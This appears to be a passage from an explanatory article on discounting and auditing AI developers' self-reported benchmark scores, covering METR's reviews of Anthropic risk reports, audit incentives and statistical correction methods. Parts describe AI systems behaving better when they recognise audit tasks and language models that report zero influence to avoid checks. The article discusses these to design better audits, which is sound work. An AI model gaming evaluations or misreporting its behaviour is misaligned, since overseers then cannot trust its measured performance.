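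In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

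METR also made its own estimate for October, concluding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. This estimate can't be paired with the August report as an independent measurement of the same quantity, because it describes a later date and measures the total acceleration, of which METR attributes about 80% to AI. The difference between the public and private versions is better evidence of understatement.

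That difference doesn't reveal a motive, because caution about a single number or concern about helping competitors could produce the same wording as a wish to stay below the threshold. Anthropic also gave METR the private version and invited the review, and the public report included bad news. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low and disclosed both an unreleased model and the lapse in the headline. To correct for the bias, a reader needs to know its size and direction, whatever its cause.

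A company's bias also doesn't always have the same sign. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Personal productivity is different from the company's rate of progress, and anyone who used the poll to measure that progress would overestimate it several times over.

#### What the redactions mean

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that hidden evidence exists, but unravelling still fails because publishing that evidence has a downside for Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement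 in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Outside reviews can also be subject to selective reporting. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But if a company can veto reviews in secret, readers of the published ones face the same problem as with a developer's benchmark scores.

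Reviews can also change the report. After examining Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR published its original review and an updated one covering changes it expected Anthropic to make. It promised another update if the final public version differed in important ways (METR, 2026). Keeping both reviews public lets readers see what the developer wrote before and after the criticism.

### How audit rules change what developers report

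A regulator with money for only a few audits might check the models whose developers report the most dangerous capabilities. This focuses audits where the risk looks highest, but it lets a developer avoid one by reporting a low score or none.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this incentive in a different setting. A language model answers a question and reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. A verifier repeatedly removes or replaces some of those parts and records how often the answer changes. The model loses points according to the squared difference between its report and the measured influence.

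If the verifier checked every part with a fixed probability, a truthful report would be best. If it concentrates on the parts reported as important, the model can do better by reporting zero for everything. Even a truthful report loses points on average, because a few checks give a noisy measurement, while a report of all zeros triggers no checks and loses nothing. Adding a bonus for each reported part that gets checked would let the model gain points by exaggerating irrelevant parts.

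The verifier should choose some of the parts it checks without regard to the report. The share it needs to choose this way depends on how noisy the checks are. Suppose two parts each change the answer half the time, and the verifier checks one of them. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, if each check consists of three trials, more than 25% of the checks must ignore the report before the developer does better by reporting honestly than by reporting nothing. With 30 trials, about 3% is enough. When the researchers explained the payoffs to five commercial language models, the models switched almost completely between honesty and suppression as the audit rule changed.

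Companies have more to consider than players trying to score points in a game, but they face a similar incentive. Suppose a developer saves $10 million in safeguards by understating a dangerous capability. If the regulator audits only high reports, no fine can deter this, because the developer's low report will never trigger an audit. If the regulator also audits a random 10% of all other models, and an audit always detects the understatement, a fine above $100 million makes the expected penalty larger than the savings. The random audits must include models with no reported score, or developers could avoid them by not reporting one.

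Audits also lose their value if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the system fails on 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of audit tasks and avoids 90% of its usual failures on those. The audit will record a failure rate of 2.8%. To prevent this, deVadoss proposes drawing the audit sample at random from real use. The auditor picks the cases in advance and publishes the list in encrypted form, so neither side can change it later and the system can't tell which cases count.

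This would work for ordinary errors, which occur in normal use. It's less suitable for dangerous capabilities, because few users ask for help with a weapon and safeguards may block those who do. To measure what the model could do without the safeguards, the evaluator still has to test it deliberately and needs the developer's cooperation to switch them off.

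## When should the report be discounted, checked or left out?

For a reader who already has an independent test, adding the developer's report makes sense only if it is likely to reduce the error. In *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2023) explain that no method of combining an unbiased estimate with a possibly biased one beats the unbiased one at every level of bias. Their example replaces the biased estimate with an arbitrary number, 42. A method that gives this number some weight does better when θ happens to be near 42 and worse when it isn't, because the number contains no information about θ.

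Using the gap between the two scores to measure the bias doesn't solve the problem, because the bias is harder to estimate than θ itself. The gap has a variance of σ² + ω², which is 13 in the running example, while the test's variance is 9.

### How much bias is too much?

Let δ be the bias that remains after the reader has subtracted β from the report. Setting aside the reader's prior for θ, a combined estimate has the form

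estimate = y + w(s − β − y),

where w is the weight on the report. Its expected squared error is w²δ² + w²ω² + (1 − w)²σ². A reader who looks only at the error variances would choose w = σ²/(σ² + ω²), which is 0.69 in the example. The expected squared error is then

w²δ² + σ²ω²/(σ² + ω²).

This is smaller than σ², the squared error of the test alone, only if δ² < σ² + ω². The remaining bias therefore has to be below √13 = 3.6 points. Oberst and colleagues call this limit the bias threshold. They recommend plotting a method's error against the bias, as a "performance curve", before using it. The table gives points on three such curves, with the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in percentage points:

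| Method | No remaining bias | 3.6 points | 10 points | 20 points | Bias threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | |
| Weight from error variances only (0.69) | 1.7 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 | 3.6 |
| Weight that allows for τ = 4 (0.31) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Weight that depends on the gap | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The last row is a method that Oberst and colleagues propose as a simple reference. It treats the squared gap between the scores as an estimate of the squared bias:

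w = σ² / ((s − β − y)² + σ² + ω²).

A large gap between the self-reported score and the test score reduces the report's weight almost to zero, which limits the error. If the two scores are independent and their variances are known, the typical error cannot exceed 1.5 times the test's own error. The method does worst when the remaining bias is about 10 points, which is large enough to do harm but often too small to detect. In simulations, it had a higher bias threshold than four published alternatives. One of them tests whether the two scores differ significantly and pools them if they don't, as many readers might do informally.

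### What a prior on the bias achieves

The third row of the table uses the weight from the Bayesian model, w = σ²/(σ² + ω² + τ²), and has a bias threshold of √(σ² + ω² + 2τ²), or 6.7 points. Rosenman, Dominici and Miratrix (2023) derive the same kind of weight in *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates*, and note that it weights each source in inverse proportion to its expected squared error.

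If the remaining bias has a standard deviation of 4 points, the Bayesian weight gives a typical error of 2.5 points on average, compared with 3.0 for the test alone. The weight based only on error variances gives 3.2, so a reader who would use that weight would do better to ignore the report. The Bayesian weight does worse than the test alone when the remaining bias exceeds 6.7 points, which happens about 9% of the time, but the gains in the other cases outweigh these losses.

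The accuracy of that average depends on the prior. If the true standard deviation τ is 10, as in Donahue's matched pairs, a reader who assumes 4 has a typical error of 3.8 points and would do better to leave the report out. A reader who assumes the correct value doesn't need to leave it out, because its weight falls to 8%.

There is an exception when a reader estimates several quantities together. In *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020) give a condition under which a combined method has a lower total expected error than the unbiased estimates alone, whatever the biases. If the estimates are equally precise and equally important, the condition requires at least four of them. An evaluator who tests four models could therefore use the developer's scores to reduce the total expected error without assuming anything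 about their bias. The guarantee doesn't cover each model separately, so it may not help someone who wants to buy only one of them.

### When the two scores contradict each other

Suppose the developer in the running example reports 95% instead of 76%, and nothing else changes. The reader expected a report of 74.2, with a standard deviation of 5.3, so this one is 3.9 standard deviations too high. A gap that large suggests that something is wrong with one of the scores. The normal model still raises the estimate of θ to 75.3 and leaves its standard deviation at 2.4, as it did with the earlier report of 90.

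The normal model behaves this way because its weights depend only on the variances, not on how well the scores agree. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they use data from adults to judge a drug for children. Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026) count 218 methods for such cases, 184 of them Bayesian, in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*. Several of the main families of methods apply directly to a developer's report.

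#### Heavy-tailed bias

One remedy is the Student-t distribution, which Lindley preferred for its heavier tails. With ν degrees of freedom, which set how heavy the tails are, the likelihood of the report is

p(s | θ) ∝ [1 + (s − β − θ)² / (ν(τ² + ω²))]^(−(ν + 1)/2).

With ν = 3, a report of 76 gives the same estimate as the normal model, 69.7 with a standard deviation of 2.4. This meets Gagnon's (2021) requirement, in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, that a heavy-tailed prior change little when the sources agree. A report of 95 gives 70.7, with a standard deviation of 3.0. The report shifts the estimate most, by about 2 points, when the developer reports about 84, and less for higher reports.

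#### A mixture of reliable and uninformative reports

Another approach assumes that the report follows the usual model with probability π and otherwise has nothing to do with θ:

p(s | θ) = π N(s; θ + β, τ² + ω²) + (1 − π)/100.

N is the normal density, and 1/100 is the density of a score that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) interprets a weight like π as the prior probability that the two sources are related. If π is 0.9, the probability that the report is reliable rises to 98% when the report is 76 and falls to 3% when it is 95. With a report of 95, the estimate is 69.4, almost the same as without the report.

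*Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) warns that the uninformative part needs care. Giving the bias a standard deviation of 1,000 points, to make this part as vague as possible, would spread the probability so thinly that a score of 95 would be very unlikely under it too. The probability that the report is reliable would then be 44% instead of 3%, and the estimate would rise to 71.9. A uniform distribution over the possible scores avoids this.

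*Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) adds that a mixture with a fixed π is a heavy-tailed prior and adapts to the data only in the way such a prior does. A newer version, the self-adapting mixture prior, sets π from the agreement between the sources. But Wang and colleagues warn that an unusual result in the trusted data can influence weights chosen this way. If the evaluator's test came out too high by luck, it would agree with an inflated report, and the reader would give the report more weight when it should get less.

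#### Power priors

A power prior raises the likelihood of the report to a power a between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × p(y | θ) × p(s | θ)^a.

Here p(s | θ) contains only the random error ω², after β is subtracted. For normal distributions, raising it to the power a multiplies the report's precision by a. With a = 0.2, the 525 questions count as 105, as in the normal model with τ = 4, so a report of 95 gives the same 75.3. But a fixed power sets no limit on the report's weight. If the developer ran 10,000 questions, a power of 0.2 would count them as 2,000, while the bias model would never count them as more than 131.

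If a has its own prior, the data can reduce the weight. When every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, a report of 95 reduces the average a to about 0.05, and the estimate is 71.2. (The formula then needs a normalising constant that depends on a, which the original version of the method omitted.) The drawback is that when the scores agree, the extra confidence comes almost entirely from the prior on a. A report of 76 gives an estimate of 70.1 with a standard deviation of only 2.1, but raises the average a only from 0.50 to 0.55. Wang and colleagues note that such priors are hard to justify.

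#### Commensurate priors

A commensurate prior keeps the normal bias but treats its standard deviation τ as unknown. Wang and colleagues point out that it is closely related to the bias models of Welton and colleagues. In the common "spike-and-slab" form, which *Combining nonexchangeable functional or survival data sources in oncology* (2015) describes, τ is either small or large:

b ~ N(β, τ²), with τ = 4 (probability 0.9) or τ = 30 (probability 0.1).

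A report of 95 makes the large value almost certain, and the estimate is 69.5.

| Model of the report | Estimate if the developer reports 76 | Estimate if the developer reports 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 69.2, SD 2.9 | 69.2, SD 2.9 |
| Normal bias, or a fixed power of 0.2 | 69.7, SD 2.4 | 75.3, SD 2.4 |
| Student-t bias | 69.7, SD 2.4 | 70.7, SD 3.0 |
| Mixture, 90% reliable | 69.7, SD 2.4 | 69.4, SD 3.0 |
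| Power prior with unknown a | 70.1, SD 2.1 | 71.2, SD 3.0 |
| Commensurate prior | 69.7, SD 2.4 | 69.5, SD 3.0 |

The choice among the Student-t, mixture and commensurate models matters little here, because all three reproduce the ordinary result when the scores agree and largely drop the report when they don't. The mixture is probably the easiest to explain, since π has a plain meaning.

All of these statistical models assume that the independent test is reliable. If the evaluator's harness had deleted the AI model's reasoning, as ARC-AGI-3's standard harness did to OpenAI's models, they would discard the self-reported score even though it was the better measurement. A gap this large is a reason to find out what the developer and the evaluator each ran before choosing a statistical correction.

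Without a test, the models can't resolve a conflict between the report and the reader's prior. With a report of 95 and a prior of 60, the mixture would give a 44% chance that the report is reliable and θ is around 85, and a 56% chance that the report is uninformative and the estimate should stay at 60. The mixture's mean would be 71, which describes neither case, and its standard deviation would be 15 points. Only more testing could help the reader tell which case is right.

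### Does the conclusion survive other assumptions?

The values of β and τ are partly guesses, so a reader should check how much the answer depends on them. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) does this for a clinical trial by varying the power a within one model and by replacing that model with a commensurate prior and a robust mixture.

For the running example, the table below varies β, τ and the number of runs behind the reported 76%. It assumes that single runs scatter by 2 points, so the best of 100 is about 5 points too high before any other bias. The entries are estimates of θ, including the independent test:

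| Expected bias β | One run: τ = 2 | τ = 4 | τ = 10 | Best of 100: τ = 2 | τ = 4 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.6 | 71.2 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 69.3 |
| 5 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 69.3 | 67.1 | 68.1 | 68.9 |
| 10 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 68.9 | 64.0 | 66.5 | 68.6 |

The estimates range from 64.0 to 72.6. Without the independent test, the same assumptions would give estimates from 60.5 to 74.8. Nearly all the spread comes from the columns with a small τ, because a small τ assumes the bias is known precisely, which makes the estimate depend heavily on β. With τ = 10, the estimate hardly changes, since the report has little weight.

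Whether to check the report depends on the decision. If a buyer needs a model that scores at least 60, every entry in the table supports the purchase, so the buyer doesn't need to settle the value of β. If the buyer needs 70, some entries support the purchase and others don't. With one run and τ = 4, the estimate reaches 70 only if β is below 4.0. Nobody knows β, the developer's average bias, to within a point, so that buyer should pay for a check.

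### Checking a random sample of questions

A check takes much less work if the developer publishes the result for every question, not just the total. Suppose a developer reports 76% on 1,000 questions and publishes which ones the model got right. An evaluator reruns 100 of them, chosen at random. The model now fails 7 questions that the developer counted as right and passes 1 that the developer counted as wrong. The developer's score on the sample is therefore 6 points too high, and the corrected score for all 1,000 questions is 76 − 6 = 70%.

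This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many cheap predictions from a machine-learning model. Here the developer's results take the place of the predictions:

estimate = (developer's score on all N questions) − (average of the developer's result minus the retest result on the n sampled questions).

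They call the second term the rectifier. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, under the name of the difference estimator.

The error is small because the two sets of results agree on 92 of the 100 questions, which adds nothing to the scatter of the differences. If D is the share of questions on which they disagree and g is the net gap, the standard error for those 1,000 questions is about

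√( (D − g²)/n ) = √( (0.08 − 0.06²)/100 ) = 2.8 points.

The retest alone would have an error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100) = 4.6 points, so the 100 audited questions give as much precision as about 275 questions in a retest alone. Much of the retest's error comes from which questions happen to be sampled. If the sample had included 80 questions that the developer counted as right instead of 76, the retest alone would have given about 74%, but the corrected estimate would still be 70%. The corrected estimate has an error of about 3 points for accuracy on a wider population of similar questions, because the 1,000 questions are themselves a sample.

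In the running example, the evaluator needed about 230 questions to get an error of 3 points, and the reader still had to guess β and τ for the developer's report. With the audit, the reader doesn't have to guess either value, because the audit measures the bias of this particular report. It corrects for a lucky run or a favourable harness as long as the evaluator's set-up is sound.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on six scientific problems. It reached the same conclusions with 15% to 60% fewer careful measurements than an analysis that used only such measurements. For a question about protein structure, it needed 316 instead of 799. Treating the predictions as measurements gave intervals that missed the true value every time.

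Question-level results could reduce false alarms in the routine checks of *Inspect Evals*, a public collection of AI benchmarks. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) reports that contributors compare a new implementation's score with a reference score and investigate differences of more than 5%. To save money, they often run only 10 to 20% of the questions. With 100 questions, chance alone would put a correct implementation outside a 5-point margin about one time in four. Comparing results question by question would lower that to less than one time in ten, if the new and reference results differed on 8% of questions in total.

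#### A Bayesian version

Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, give each unknown rate its own posterior and combine random draws from them. Suppose the audited sample contained 76 questions that the developer counted as right and 24 it counted as wrong. The retest confirmed 69 of the 76 successes and found 1 success among the other 24. With a weak prior for both rates, the posterior mean of θ is

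0.76 × 0.903 + 0.24 × 0.060 = 0.70,

with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the same as before. Hofer and colleagues likewise found that the Bayesian intervals for the basic method were virtually identical to the classical ones. The advantage of the Bayesian form is that a reader can add other information, such as the prior of 60 ± 10, which would lower the estimate to 69.3.

#### When the full correction makes things worse

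If the developer's results and the retest often disagree on individual questions, subtracting the rectifier adds more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) therefore introduces a weight between 0, which uses the retest alone, and 1, which applies the full correction. The best weight depends on the correlation between the two sets of results. In each row below, the developer's score is 76% and the net gap is 6 points:

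| Retest of 100 loses / gains | Correlation | Error with full correction | Best weight | Error with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 0 | 0.86 | 2.4 | 0.92 | 2.4 |
| 7 / 1 | 0.81 | 2.8 | 0.87 | 2.7 |
| 13 / 7 | 0.50 | 4.4 | 0.54 | 4.0 |
| 20 / 14 | 0.14 | 5.8 | 0.15 | 4.5 |

The retest alone has an error of 4.6 points in every row. The conditions in the lower rows are more likely for agentic tasks, where the same model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next.

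*PPI++* says its intervals always improve on those from the careful measurements alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only for large samples, because the evaluator has to estimate the best weight from the same few questions. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.10 for an audit of 100 questions and 0.24 for an audit of 20. The formula for right-or-wrong results is more complicated, but this limit is a useful rule of thumb.

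Small audits can also give false confidence. In one experiment with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 measurements, the standard *PPI++* intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Estimating the weight on one half of the sample and applying it to the other half fixes most of this problem, but requires a higher correlation. With 100 questions and a strong correlation, as in the example, an evaluator can simply use the full correction and lose almost nothing.

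#### What an audit leaves uncorrected

The calculation requires a random sample of questions, drawn after the developer has published its results. If the developer knew in advance which 100 questions the evaluator would check, it could report those honestly and inflate the other 900. The evaluator can choose some questions more often than others, as long as it knows the probabilities and accounts for them in the estimate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier answers determine which models people compare next.

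An audit applies to one model only, since *PPI++*, as Fiedler notes, needs data from each model it corrects.

An audit also cannot detect errors that the developer and the evaluator share, such as leaked questions or a wrong answer key, because the rectifier measures only the difference between their results. It cannot cover benchmarks that the developer left out, because the evaluator draws the sample from the published results.
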